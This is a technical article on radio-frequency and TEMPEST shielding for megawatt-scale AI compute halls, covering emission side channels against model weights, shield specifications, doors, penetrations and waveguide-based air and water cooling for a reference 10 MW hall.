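# Radio-frequency shielding for megawatt-scale AI compute halls: engineering, testing and cost

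## What a shield does and why an AI compute hall might need one

A radio-frequency shield is a closed metal envelope that keeps electromagnetic signals from entering or leaving a room. Governments have long shielded equipment that handles secrets or must survive a nuclear attack. Since 2024, AI security specialists have proposed similar protection for frontier model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. A thief who copied the weights could run the system. The computers that hold them draw megawatts, and the shield has to let power in, heat out and data across without leaving gaps for other signals to pass through.

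The US Navy's handbook on shielded enclosures, *MIL-HDBK-1195*, gives two reasons to build one. A shield can keep outside interference away from sensitive equipment, or it can prevent eavesdroppers from recording signals emitted by the equipment inside. The US government calls the study and control of such revealing signals TEMPEST.

### How information leaks out of a computer

Any conductor that carries a changing current gives off an electromagnetic wave. A computer is full of such conductors, from the wiring on its chips to the cables behind the rack, and each acts as a small, inefficient antenna. In a digital chip, the energy a circuit uses varies with the bits it changes, so the current depends on the data and the wave carries information about it. An eavesdropper who knows the input to a calculation can guess a secret value, predict how the chip's power use would vary if the guess were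 right, and compare the prediction with recordings. The guess that correlates best is probably the secret. Researchers call this correlation power analysis and first used it to extract encryption keys from chips.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, on a consumer graphics card and put an antenna 100 cm from the chip, with glass in between. Using a radio receiver tuned to 2,565 MHz, one of the chip's clock frequencies, they could tell how many tokens (word fragments) the model was generating. With 2 million recordings, they could also rank the candidates for a single weight, and the true value came near the top. That second test made the attacker's task much easier by assuming that seven neighboring weights were already known, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth.

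The researchers say that nobody could yet exploit the distant leak in practice, and that metal shielding would solve it. In a hall, the signals from thousands of chips would overlap, which ought to make eavesdropping even harder. The researchers' stronger attack used a probe held right above the chip, and a shielded room would not prevent this because the attacker would already be inside.

Signals also leave along metal cables and pipes. The switching currents inside a server travel back up its power cable, so a cable that runs straight through a shield carries them out of the room. *MIL-HDBK-1195* explains that a leak at a bad seam creates small voltage differences on the shield's outer surface. If a metal pipe is joined to that surface, current flows along the pipe to ground and carries the signal wherever the pipe goes, possibly beyond the guarded area. The handbook's remedy is a length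 of nonconducting pipe just outside the wall. Every wire, including telephone and alarm wires, needs a filter where it crosses the shield.

### Why shielding entered AI security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND, brought the threat into AI companies' planning. It sorts defenses into five levels by the attacker each should stop. A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly "thwart most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft with its own shielding rules, compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. At Level 4, RAND asks only for defense against the simplest eavesdropping on emissions, for instance by keeping machines that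 hold weights away from windows and thin shared walls. At SL5, the weights need protection equivalent to that of the most sensitive US intelligence. The government keeps such intelligence in an accredited secure room called a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), and the rules for SCIFs include TEMPEST countermeasures such as shielding.

Many of the experts RAND consulted think an eavesdropper could not steal the weights themselves through emissions, because the files are huge and emissions leak data slowly. If a listener recovered one correct bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes, while a single terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. The key is therefore the realistic target, but a thief who has it must still get the encrypted weights by some other route.

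Leaks can also be deliberate. RAND lists demonstrations in which malicious software on an isolated computer turned the memory circuits into a Wi-Fi transmitter, or made a disk cable broadcast at 6 GHz. A closed shield blocks both deliberate and accidental signals, which is an advantage in a hall whose owner has cut every outside network connection.

It is unsettled how much AI companies should worry about this. RAND's interviewees disagreed widely about side-channel attacks, which exploit such unintended leaks, and the study's examples mostly concern cipher machines, keyboards and ordinary processors. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, judges that AI hardware is likely poorly defended and adds that proprietary designs make this hard for outsiders to check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that,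 outside classified settings, ordinary building standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions. A shield is therefore a precaution against very capable attackers, and the strength of the case for one depends on how seriously one takes SL5 as a goal.

### Measuring a shield in decibels

Engineers state how well a shield works as its shielding effectiveness: how much weaker a signal is with the shield in place than without it. The unit is the decibel (dB), which is logarithmic. If E₁ is the field strength without the shield and E₂ the strength with it, and P₁ and P₂ are the corresponding powers, then

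SE = 20 log₁₀(E₁/E₂) = 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂)

Every 20 dB cuts the field tenfold and the power a hundredfold.

| Shielding effectiveness | Field falls by a factor of | Power falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 10 | 100 |
| 50 dB | about 316 | 100,000 |
| 80 dB | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 100 dB | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Because decibels are logarithmic, a 100 dB shield lets through about 300 times less field than a 50 dB one. These two levels matter most in practice. *TEMPEST-Shielded Facilities*, a chapter of the US Army's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and TEMPEST Protection for Facilities* (1990), gives 50 dB as the nominal level for a room that only has to stop secrets from leaking out, and 100 dB for high-level shields such as those against a nuclear pulse. A shielding figure also needs a frequency range, since the same enclosure can perform very differently at 14 kHz and at 10 GHz.

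### Why the metal is rarely the weak point

A metal sheet weakens a radio wave in two ways. It reflects part of the wave, because air and metal have very different wave impedances (the ratio of electric to magnetic field). The rest enters the metal and drives currents that turn its energy into heat. The total loss in decibels is the sum of these two losses, with a small correction for waves that reflect back and forth inside the sheet.

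Absorption is the easier of the two to calculate. A field dies away exponentially as it goes deeper, and the skin depth δ is the distance over which it falls to about 37 percent of its value at the surface:

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ₀ μᵣ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, f the frequency, μ₀ the magnetic constant (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per meter) and μᵣ the relative permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal absorbs about 8.7 dB. For mild steel, a resistivity of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-meters and a relative permeability of 200 are reasonable round values, though both vary between steels. The table uses these values for a light sheet 0.45 mm thick and a heavy one 3.4 mm thick.

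| Frequency | Skin depth in mild steel | Absorption in 0.45 mm | Absorption in 3.4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 1.8 mm | 2 dB | 16 dB |
| 14 kHz | 0.12 mm | 32 dB | 247 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.014 mm | 275 dB | over 2,000 dB |

Thickness matters much only at the frequency of the power grid. From 14 kHz upward, the heavy sheet absorbs far more than 100 dB, even without reflection. Steel loses permeability as frequency rises, so the last row overstates its absorption, but even with a relative permeability of 1 the heavy sheet would absorb about 147 dB at 1 MHz. Designers choose heavy steel for other reasons. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), a guide specification for US military construction, warns that a thickness chosen for attenuation alone may be too little, since thin sheet can warp or burn through during welding and the structure may need something stronger.

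These calculations assume an infinite sheet with no holes. In a finished enclosure, *MIL-HDBK-1195* puts doors first among the things that limit shielding, followed by bolted or gasketed seams, metal conductors that pass through the wall, and openings for air and drains. A crack or poor joint acts as an antenna, because currents on the inner surface excite it and it radiates on the other side.

Even small openings can severely weaken a shield. For a rough calculation, assume a total shield surface of 4,680 square meters, about right for a large computer hall, with power falling evenly on it and passing only through open holes, in proportion to their area. To let through one part in 100,000 of the power, which is 50 dB, the holes could add up to 468 square centimeters, about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. At 100 dB they could add up to only half a square millimeter. In practice, leakage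 also depends on the shape of an opening and its size relative to the wavelength. A round hole much smaller than the wavelength passes less power than its area suggests, but a long thin crack can pass much more, so the kilometers of seam in a large hall must be closed carefully.

### Secrets going out, a pulse coming in

Most public engineering work on large shields concerns a different danger, the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which is the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. According to WBDG, an online guide to building design, the pulse's fast first phase couples directly into equipment and also arrives as current induced in the wiring.

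The US government keeps many TEMPEST limits classified. RAND points to the public technical specifications for SCIFs but advises readers to consult government bodies for the full requirements. Much more of the guidance on HEMP protection is public. This includes the main US military standard for fixed sites, MIL-STD-188-125, the NAVFAC guide specification that applies it, and, for civilian operators, CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019). Because TEMPEST and HEMP protection both require a closed metal box with treated openings, HEMP documents are the best public guide to building a large TEMPEST shield. NAVFAC says that builders also use its HEMP specification where TEMPEST techniques are not sufficient.

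The borrowing has limits because the two jobs differ. The usual unclassified figure for a HEMP's peak field is 50,000 volts per meter. A 100 dB shield reduces that to half a volt per meter, and the designer then has to determine whether the equipment inside would survive. The pulse is very brief, and one published limit can serve every site.

A TEMPEST signal is tiny at the source. Whether anything recognizable reaches the nearest place where a listener could put an antenna depends on the site and on how long the listener records, since averaging months of recordings reduces the noise. In the simplest case, where the receiver's own noise is the obstacle, a 50 dB shield multiplies the number of recordings an attacker needs by 100,000. The 2 million recordings in the *Kraken* test would become 200 billion, and behind 100 dB they would become 20 quadrillion. Real attacks will not scale so cleanly,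 but a shield of this kind forces an attacker to record for longer or get closer, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes enough.

Another difference is frequency, possibly the most important one for AI hardware. By default, NAVFAC's specification requires 100 dB of shielding from 14 kHz to 1 GHz, but the graphics card that Horvath and colleagues recorded leaked at about 2.6 GHz. A hall built to those defaults could pass every required test without showing that it blocks that frequency. The specification lets a designer set a higher frequency limit, and older National Security Agency requirements already ran to 10 GHz. Building to a higher limit is harder than specifying it, because higher-frequency waves leak through smaller holes.

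HEMP and TEMPEST protection also call for shields of different sizes. Against HEMP, the Army advises enclosing as much essential equipment as possible, because a command post cannot run for long without cooling. For TEMPEST, *TEMPEST-Shielded Facilities* recommends enclosing the smallest volume that will hold the machines handling secrets, and notes that shielding an entire facility for TEMPEST alone is seldom necessary. An AI hall can leave its chillers and generators outside a TEMPEST shield, but the machines that process the weights may fill nearly the whole floor, so even the smallest suitable shield could be large.

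### A reference hall, and what evidence exists

The reference hall is an imaginary shielded box 60 m long, 30 m wide and 6 m high, with 10 MW of computing inside. Its floor and ceiling cover 1,800 square meters each and its four walls cover 1,080 in total, which gives the 4,680 square meters of shield used above. The cost of shielding rises roughly in proportion to this area.

The reference hall is large for a shielded room, but not unprecedented. When the Navy wrote *MIL-HDBK-1195*, it already had systems that needed more than 1,858 square meters of shielded floor. Standard modular enclosures, according to the Army, only went up to about 93 square meters, a nineteenth of the hall's area. The hall's power density is much more unusual than its size. It uses about 5.6 kW per square meter of floor, and nearly all of that becomes heat that must leave through the shield. The hall is small for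 an AI cluster. IAPS describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, while 10 MW can run at most ten thousand chips that each draw a kilowatt or more.

There seems to be no public account of a shielded AI hall at hyperscale, the size at which the largest cloud companies build, though a classified one may exist. The public evidence varies in quality. Military specifications set out in detail what a builder must achieve, and engineers can extend their rules to 10 MW by calculation, but neither the specifications nor the calculations prove that a finished hall would pass. Built facilities are better evidence, though they served other purposes and mostly drew less power. Test and maintenance reports record where real shields leak and how they age. Cost studies deal mainly with government rooms, and the proposals that explicitly mention AI describe buildings that nobody has reported finishing.

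## Specifications: how a large shielded enclosure is built

The US military publishes detailed instructions for building large shields in the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications. The Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), the Air Force and the Navy's construction command (NAVFAC) share these templates for the technical part of a building contract. A designer deletes what a project does not need, chooses among options in brackets and fills in the blanks. The remaining clauses become requirements when the contractor signs. The templates also include advice on these choices, in notes that the designer removes before the contract goes out. An AI company building for itself need not follow the templates, though it could copy their clauses into its own contracts.

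NAVFAC issued the current guide for large shields in May 2026. It replaced USACE's *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), which is still useful because it has clauses on bolted shields and concrete-covered floors that the new guide lacks. The US Army's 1990 pamphlet on pulse and TEMPEST protection is a "general reference work", so it too is advisory, even where its sample clauses use "shall".

None of these documents quite fits an AI hall. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) requires 100 dB up to 10 GHz by default, which would cover the 2.6 GHz leak from the *Kraken* experiment, but it is for rooms under 50 square meters, and the reference hall is 36 times that size. The 2026 guide is for large shields, but its default requirement stops at 1 GHz. Both tell designers of larger enclosures to contact NAVFAC's engineering office before they begin.

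### Welded steel or bolted panels

A welded shield is a single layer of steel. NAVFAC's default is hot-rolled sheet 3.4 mm thick, with seams that overlap by at least 50 mm or meet edge to edge. Welders close every seam by metal inert gas (MIG) welding, in which an electric arc melts a wire into the joint while gas keeps air away. NAVFAC allows no slag, gas pockets or gaps in a seam, and welders must grind out and reweld any defect. Heat buckles thin sheet, so welders may work only between 10 and 32 °C and out of direct sunlight, and the finished plates may warp by no more than 1 mm per meter.

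The documents give conflicting thicknesses for the steel. One note in the 2026 guide gives 4.76 mm as usual for welded construction, and another gives 1.9 mm. *Design and Specification Process*, a chapter of the Army's pamphlet, gives a usual range of about 2.7 to 3.4 mm but then sets a minimum of 4.76 mm, citing the great difficulty of welding thinner steel. Even the thinnest of these sheets absorbs enough, but the reference hall's shield would weigh about 70 tonnes at 1.9 mm, 125 tonnes at 3.4 mm and 175 tonnes at 4.76 mm. If the sheets measured 1.2 by 3 m, welders would have to close about 5.5 km of seam.

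A bolted shield is made of factory-built panels. USACE describes panels with a 19 mm core of plywood or hardboard and a skin of galvanized steel, at least 0.55 mm thick, glued to each side. Steel channels clamp the edges of neighboring panels together, with a screw every 75 to 100 mm, and the installer tightens every screw to the same torque. With panels of 1.2 by 3 m, the reference hall would need at least 55,000 screws. The joints are the weak point because they conduct well only while the metal stays clean and the pressure stays even.

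| | Welded sheet | Bolted panels |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding level | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Steel | One layer, 3.4 mm by default | Two skins, at least 0.55 mm each |
| Joint | Continuous weld | Clamped channel with screws |
| Intended service life | Long | 10 years or less |
| Repair | Grind out and weld again | More upkeep, with access to every panel |
| Relocation | Crew must cut it apart | Crew can unscrew and rebuild it |

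The Army's objection to bolted and riveted seams goes further than USACE's. The Army's *Design and Specification Process* says these seams have a well-documented history of poor upkeep and costly repairs, do not meet requirements above 50 dB, and end up costing more than welded shields. The chapter gives no measurements or repair bills to support this, and its objection concerns shields against a nuclear pulse. For low-level TEMPEST rooms, the same chapter recommends mechanical seams, and the Army's *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts* pairs 50 dB TEMPEST shielding with clamped sheets only about 0.45 to 0.76 mm thick.

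So panels deserve more consideration for an AI hall than for a command bunker. The Army concedes that their low first cost is "very enticing". They arrive finished, and a crew can screw them together without certified welders or a narrow range of working temperatures. This should be faster than welding, although none of the guides gives a construction time. An owner could also take the shield down and rebuild it around a different layout for the next generation of hardware. Each generation will probably stay in use for less than ten years.

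In a hall this large, bolted panels would have to hold 50 dB along kilometers of clamped joint, and maintenance staff would have to be able to reach all of it, including the joints behind racks and above pipes. If the owner later decided that the hall needed 100 dB, tightening the screws would not raise the shielding to that level. Panels are a reasonable choice if 50 dB is enough and the layout leaves room to work on them, but for 100 dB over many years, the guides support only welding.

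### The floor, walls and roof

The floor is the hardest part of a shield to reach once the building is finished. USACE has the contractor wait at least 14 days after pouring the structural slab, then lay steel sheets outward from the center of the room, overlapping them like shingles and welding every joint. After the seams pass a leak test, the contractor covers them with a vapor barrier and 100 mm of reinforced concrete. This top slab holds the anchor bolts for equipment, so nobody has to drill into the shield, but it also buries 38 percent of the reference hall's shield. According to a designer's note, the Air Force opposed the practice because of problems with testing and repair, and required a waiver for it.

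None of the guides gives a floor load for AI racks. If a loaded rack weighs 1.5 tonnes and stands on 0.6 by 1.2 m of floor, it exerts about 20 kilopascals, or 2 tonnes per square meter. A top slab spreads that load. Without one, the steel needs firm support from below, because a heavy rack rolling over a hollow would bend the plate and strain its welds. The Army's sample clauses in *Design and Specification Process* require the contractor to cut out and replace most floor plates that have a hump higher than 19 mm or a hollow underneath longer than 0.9 m. There is good reason to use that clause for an AI hall with either type of floor.

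NAVFAC advises designers of large facilities to set the shield at least 1 m inside the building's outer walls, but says cost and construction often prevent this. The gap lets people test and repair the shield from both sides. Around the reference hall, it would add 184 square meters, or about 10 percent, to the floor area. The steel sheets hang on metal strips no more than 600 mm apart, and the contractor must weld around every fastener that goes through the shield.

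The roof has to span 30 m, and in 3.4 mm steel it weighs about 48 tonnes without any pipes or power cables hung from it. For bolted ceilings, USACE gives the option of adjustable, nonconducting hangers from the building's roof structure and limits sag to 1/270 of the span, which would be 11 cm across the full width of the hall. NAVFAC has no equivalent clause for welded roofs and leaves it to the designer to show on the drawings everything the shielded ceiling must carry. Columns could shorten the span, but each column that went through the shield would need a continuous weld or braze around it.

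Temperature is a bigger problem in a long hall than in a small room. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 60 m shield grows by 14 mm when it warms by 20 degrees. If the building around it stays cool and holds it in place, thin sheets may buckle. NAVFAC tells designers to allow for this movement, as well as for settling and earthquakes, but its guide does not address the expansion joints that large enclosures may need. An expansion joint in a shield has to flex without opening an electrical gap. A folded strip of steel, welded along both edges, might do this, but the hall's designer will have to work out and test the details.

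Rust and most paints conduct poorly, so the contractor has to start with clean, rust-free steel and use metals that do not corrode each other. Some surfaces need paint and others must stay bare. For example, NAVFAC asks for primer on doors, and for a label on air-sealed doors that warns painters not to paint the contact surfaces. Zinc coatings protect steel well, but a welder has to remove them from the joint before welding.

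A shield also needs a ground connection for electrical safety. The Army's method, described in *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts*, is to weld a metal stud to each face of the shield without piercing the steel. Fault current at power-grid frequency can pass through the sheet from one stud to the other, but radio-frequency current cannot easily do so because its skin depth is much smaller. NAVFAC provides grounding studs only for enclosures under 100 square meters. For shielded facilities in general, it recommends an equipotential ground plane, a broad conducting layer or grid that keeps all the equipment at nearly the same voltage.

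For a TEMPEST shield, NAVFAC's small-room guide requires metal conduits outside the wall to have a nonmetallic break at least 150 mm long, starting within 50 mm of the wall. The Army considers such breaks undesirable in a shield against a nuclear pulse. An AI hall whose owner cares only about eavesdropping can follow the TEMPEST rule.

### Doors

The Army calls doors "the single weakest link" in a shield because they wear faster than any other part and people misuse them more. The usual design has a brass blade, called a knife edge, around the door or its frame. When the door shuts, the blade slides between two rows of finger stock, which are springy strips of beryllium copper or stainless steel, making hundreds of small contacts that take the place of a weld. NAVFAC requires at least three latching points to press the seal together and a handle that takes no more than 67 newtons of force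 to work, roughly the weight of 7 kg.

The alternative is a sliding door that compressed air pushes against its frame. It has no fingers to break, and the metal surfaces touch along a strip at least 75 mm wide. According to the Army's *Design and Specification Process*, such a door shields better than one with finger stock when it works. But it often breaks down, and repairs need specialists and special parts, so the Army recommends it only for cargo doors and other large, seldom-used entries.

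The main entrance has two doors with a vestibule between them, so the shield stays closed as people pass through. An electrical interlock stops both doors from opening at once, with an override and an alarm for emergencies. The lock must release in a power failure so that nobody is trapped. For large facilities, the Army makes the vestibule a welded steel tunnel about 15 m long, which it credits with up to 40 dB of extra attenuation. The tunnel acts as a waveguide below cutoff, a metal tube too narrow to carry radio waves below a certain frequency. A corridor 2 m wide has a cutoff of about 75 MHz, so a signal at 2.6 GHz could travel along it. In an AI hall, a vestibule therefore helps mostly by keeping one good door shut at all times.

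Accessibility rules also limit a civilian owner's choice of door. According to a NAVFAC designer's note, knife-edge doors do not meet these rules at the threshold, and designers may use them only on military installations built exclusively for able-bodied personnel. A private company would probably need a flat or recessed threshold, or a different type of door.

### Moving racks in and out

A command post can keep the same equipment for years, so its large door seldom has to open. An AI hall is likely to replace its racks much more often. If the reference hall holds 100 racks of 100 kW each and the owner replaces them all every four years, each full replacement takes 200 trips through the door, 100 out and 100 in. NAVFAC expects a door design to survive 100,000 openings and closings in testing, so the number of trips is not the main difficulty.

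The size and weight of the racks matter more. NAVFAC's default doorway is 2,135 mm high. A rack with 48 standard slots has 2,134 mm of mounting space, so its frame and wheels would make it too tall to fit through upright. The portable ramp that protects the threshold of a personnel door has to bear only 227 kg on a small patch, while a 1.5-tonne rack puts at least 375 kg on one of its four wheels. The ramp for a double equipment door has to bear 907 kg, which is enough, but it may be as steep as one in four. Pushing the rack up that slope would take about as much force as lifting 360 kg, and a slip could crush the finger stock or bend the door frame. A hall where regular deliveries are expected should have a taller door, a level threshold, and a vestibule long enough to hold a rack and its handlers with both doors shut.

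An owner would also want to replace all 100 racks within a few weeks, because idle computing is expensive. The Army accepts an air-sealed door there because people seldom use it, but that reason is weaker during weeks of frequent use. A jammed door could leave the hall unshielded or stop the work. The owner could instead weld a steel plate over a large opening and cut it out for each replacement. Each time, the owner would have to clear the hall of secrets, weld the plate back and retest the shield before restarting, so this makes sense only if replacements are rare and come in large batches.

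Between replacements, technicians will carry failed servers, cables and pumps through the smaller doors. The 2007 USACE guide required doors to last 100,000 cycles and 15 years, which allows about 18 openings a day. At 100 openings a day, a door would reach 100,000 cycles in less than three years. Command posts can be busy too, but an AI hall combines everyday foot traffic with heavy deliveries, and each can damage the seals.

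### The list of protected items

A finished shield depends on thousands of parts whose purpose is not obvious, so NAVFAC requires a schedule of "hardness critical items", every part or feature that provides the protection. These include the steel and its welds, doors, filters, surge arresters, honeycomb vents and waveguides. The contractor identifies the items while preparing the detailed drawings, marks them with a symbol and tags the filters and surge arresters.

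A second schedule lists every penetration, with its location, size, type and contents. Any hole not on the schedule, even one for a mounting bolt, needs written approval from the government's contracting officer. Under the Army's sample clauses, a contractor who makes an unauthorized hole repairs it at its own expense. The Army also advises bringing most services in through one small shielded room on the outside of the enclosure, which makes them easier to check. The contractor hands over the as-built schedule and the maintenance manual at least three months before anyone moves in.

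These lists were designed for buildings that change slowly. A new generation of AI racks may need different cooling pipes, thicker power cables and more fiber. Each change means a new entry in the schedule and often a new hole in the shield. NAVFAC's guide already provides for shielded conduits for future equipment, and an AI hall could go further by including capped pipes and spare filter positions from the start. The company would also need someone with the contracting officer's power to refuse a new hole, even when the hole would get a cluster running sooner.

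### Keeping the seams in reach

The order of construction matters because a seam that nobody can reach is a seam that nobody can repair. For very large or complex projects, NAVFAC suggests starting with a test module, a cube 2.4 m on each side, on which the contractor tries out its welding, penetrations and tests. The main work then proceeds as follows:

1. The contractor closes the building against the weather before installing any shielding.
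2. Test wires go under the floor shield. Inspectors check the floor welds before any concrete covers them.
3. Welders complete the walls and roof, and testers check every seam.
4. With the shield and its penetrations complete but the wall finishes not yet on, testers measure the shielding. After repairs and approval, the contractor may cover the steel, except around penetrations.
5. When the building is ready for occupancy, testers measure the shield again.

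The Army's 1990 example puts the floor shield down before the building's structure goes up. NAVFAC's weather rule does not allow that order, so a contractor cannot simply combine clauses from the two documents. Under both documents, the shield must pass its first full measurement before the contractor installs equipment that would block repairs, so an AI company may have to store its racks while welders fix leaks. Doors also need protection during the work, so the Army has contractors keep them open, with plywood over the contacts, until construction in the area ends.

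Builders may fail to meet the specification, so NAVFAC requires time for repairs and retests, and makes contractors report failed measurements along with successful ones. Some projects classify the results, so outsiders may never see them. One designer's note also warns that, in limited testing, no existing combination of filter and surge arrester had survived the simulated later phases of a nuclear pulse, although MIL-STD-188-125 includes those tests. The same warning appeared in the 2007 guide and may be out of date, and an AI hall does not need to survive a pulse to prevent information leaks. NAVFAC's default clause calls for a shielding fabricator that has supervised two similar enclosures which "operated satisfactorily", but the guide does not name any.

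## Calculation: removing megawatts of heat by water and by air

Removing the reference hall's 10 MW of heat by air or water requires holes in the steel shield. Each hole must be a waveguide below cutoff, and its maximum width depends on the highest frequency the shield must block and on whether the hole carries air or water.

### Why a narrow tube blocks radio waves

The electric field along the surface of a good conductor is close to zero, so a wave inside a metal tube can only take patterns that fit between the walls. For the lowest-frequency pattern in a round tube, the field varies with distance z along the tube as e^(−γz), where

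γ² = (3.68/D)² − (2πf√εᵣ/c)²

Here D is the bore (inside diameter), f is the frequency and c is the speed of light. The relative permittivity εᵣ measures how strongly the material in the tube responds to an electric field, and for air it is 1. The 3.68 comes from the Bessel functions that describe waves in a round tube.

In a narrow tube, the term with D is larger, γ is a real number and the field dies away exponentially. In a wide one, the frequency term is larger, γ is imaginary and the wave travels freely. The two terms are equal at the cutoff frequency:

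f_c = 17.6 / (D√εᵣ), in GHz with D in centimeters

Below cutoff, a tube of length L weakens the wave by

A = 32 (L/D) √(1 − (f/f_c)²), in decibels

Far below cutoff, the square root is nearly 1, and each diameter of length adds about 32 dB of attenuation. This attenuation falls as the frequency approaches cutoff, slowly at first and then very fast. According to Electronic Design's *Shielding*, the tube reflects the energy back toward its source rather than absorbing it.

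| Frequency as a share of cutoff | Loss per diameter of length | Loss in a tube 5 diameters long |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 32 dB | 159 dB |
| 1/3 | 30 dB | 151 dB |
| 2/3 | 24 dB | 119 dB |
| 9/10 | 14 dB | 70 dB |
| 99/100 | 5 dB | 23 dB |

Designers therefore stay well below cutoff. For honeycomb, the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-419A* sets the highest usable frequency at a third of cutoff. USACE accepts a smaller margin. It asks for a cutoff at least 1.5 times the highest frequency, with a tube five diameters long for 100 dB or three for 50 dB. By the formula, those tubes provide at least 119 dB and 72 dB, about 20 dB above each target.

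For a shield that works up to 1 GHz, USACE allows a bore of up to 10 cm. The Army's *Design and Specification Process* sets the same limit, but reduces it to 1 cm where TEMPEST rules extend the range to 10 GHz. An air-filled 10 cm pipe has a cutoff of 1.76 GHz, so the 2.6 GHz signal from the *Kraken* experiment would pass through it. To block that signal with USACE's margin, the bore could be no wider than about 4.5 cm.

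No wire may run through such a tube, because a conductor down the middle turns it into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff and carries every frequency. USACE bans even the rods that operate louvers. Bare glass fiber can pass through because it does not conduct.

### Cooling the hall with outside air

The volume of air that carries away a heat load P is

V = P / (ρ c_p ΔT)

where ρ is the density of air (1.2 kg per cubic meter), c_p its heat capacity (1,005 joules per kilogram per kelvin) and ΔT its temperature rise. For 10 MW and a rise of 12 K, the hall needs about 690 cubic meters per second. That would replace all the air in the hall every 16 seconds.

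Builders use honeycomb vents because a single open duct for this flow would be far too wide to block radio waves. The vents are panels of small metal tubes set side by side, each of which is a waveguide below cutoff. At an air speed of 2.5 m/s, the hall would need 276 square meters of honeycomb to let the air in and the same area to let it out. Together the vents would cover half the area of the walls.

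Fans could push the air through quite easily. ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Waveguide Air Vents* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, lists the pressure drop for two cell sizes at four speeds. Converted to metric units and applied to the reference hall, the figures are:

| Air speed | Pressure drop, 3.18 mm cells | Pressure drop, 4.76 mm cells | Vent area needed each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 6 Pa | 4 Pa | 340 m² |
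| 3.0 m/s | 9 Pa | 6 Pa | 227 m² |
| 4.1 m/s | 11 Pa | 9 Pa | 170 m² |
| 5.1 m/s | 15 Pa | 12 Pa | 136 m² |

Even at the highest speed with the finer cells, fans that are 60 percent efficient would use only about 35 kW to overcome the resistance of both sets of vents, or about a third of one percent of the hall's computing power. The vents would still exceed USACE's pressure-drop limit of 2.5 Pa at 5.1 m/s. The limit comes from a guide that permits cells up to 10 cm across for a 1 GHz shield, and wide cells resist the air much less. An owner who wants protection to 10 GHz will have to relax that limit.

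The bigger problem is installing that much vent and keeping it tight. If each panel is 60 cm square, 553 square meters of honeycomb takes more than 1,500 panels. Their edges total 3.7 km, compared with about 5.5 km of welded seams in the whole shell. Vent edges are also harder to seal than plain sheet. ETS-Lindgren solders its honeycomb together and warns welders to keep the joint between honeycomb and frame below 150 °C, which means welding in short, separated lengths. USACE asks for heavy frames to draw the heat away.

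Where welding and soldering are not feasible, ETS-Lindgren accepts a conductive gasket with fasteners no more than about 10 cm apart. The Navy's *MIL-HDBK-1195* prohibits gaskets in air vents because vibration, moisture and changing temperatures speed up corrosion where different metals meet. An air-cooled hall would expose every panel to those conditions. The handbook dates from 1988 and gaskets may have improved since, but relying on that improvement would be risky in a hall with kilometers of joints.

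At this flow, outdoor air with 20 micrograms of fine dust per cubic meter would bring in about 1.2 kg of dust a day, and cells 3 mm wide catch lint easily. Filters in front of the vents would stop most of it, but they would need regular replacement and the fans would use more power. USACE requires access doors in the ducts so that staff can maintain the honeycomb. If dirt blocked a fifth of the cells, the air would have to move 25 percent faster through the others.

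The choice of metal matters at low frequencies, where the waveguide formula is unreliable because a slowly changing magnetic field can pass through thin cell walls. ETS-Lindgren rates steel honeycomb at 120 dB and brass at 70 dB against a 20 kHz magnetic field, and both at 25 dB at 1 kHz. It recommends brass for humid places, so a shield that has to work from 14 kHz may need steel honeycomb and dry air. Metal ducts need a collar of rubber, canvas or wood where they meet the shield, to keep currents on the duct from reaching the wall.

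None of this rules out cooling by outside air. It would make the vents the largest and most delicate part of the shield.

### Carrying the heat out in water

Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree of warming. Its heat capacity is 4,186 joules per kilogram per kelvin, so with a rise of 10 K the hall needs

10,000,000 / (4,186 × 10) = 239 kg/s

At 2.5 m/s, that flow needs less than 0.1 square meters of pipe bore, plus the same area for the return. Thirteen pipes of 10 cm bore in each direction would be enough. The air vents would need nearly 2,900 times the area, so water should carry most of the heat.

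Many AI racks already use liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through metal cold plates on the hottest chips. If the coolant warms by 10 K, removing each kilowatt of heat takes about 1.4 liters per minute, so a 100 kW rack needs about 143 liters per minute if liquid removes all its heat. A coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, transfers heat from the rack's coolant to the building's water without mixing them. If these units stand inside the shield, only the building's water has to pass through it.

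In many designs, fans still cool memory, power supplies and other parts, and the share of heat removed by air varies from rack to rack. If air removes 15 percent of the reference hall's heat, or 1.5 MW, a 12 K temperature rise requires about 104 cubic meters of air per second. Passing that air through the shield would still require 41 square meters of honeycomb for intake and the same area for exhaust. It is much easier to keep the air inside and blow it through water-cooled coils. This doesn't increase the total water flow as long as the coil water also warms by 10 K. If the racks were cooled entirely by liquid, the hall would need coils only for heat from lighting, switchgear and warm surfaces.

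Coils need cooler water than cold plates do, which complicates the plumbing. Chips run hot enough for cold plates to cool them with water at 40 °C, but a coil at 40 °C could not keep the room at 25 °C. The hall may therefore need separate warm and cool water circuits, each with its own pipes through the shield. Moisture also condenses on pipes colder than the room's dew point, and water dripping down a steel shield will rust it.

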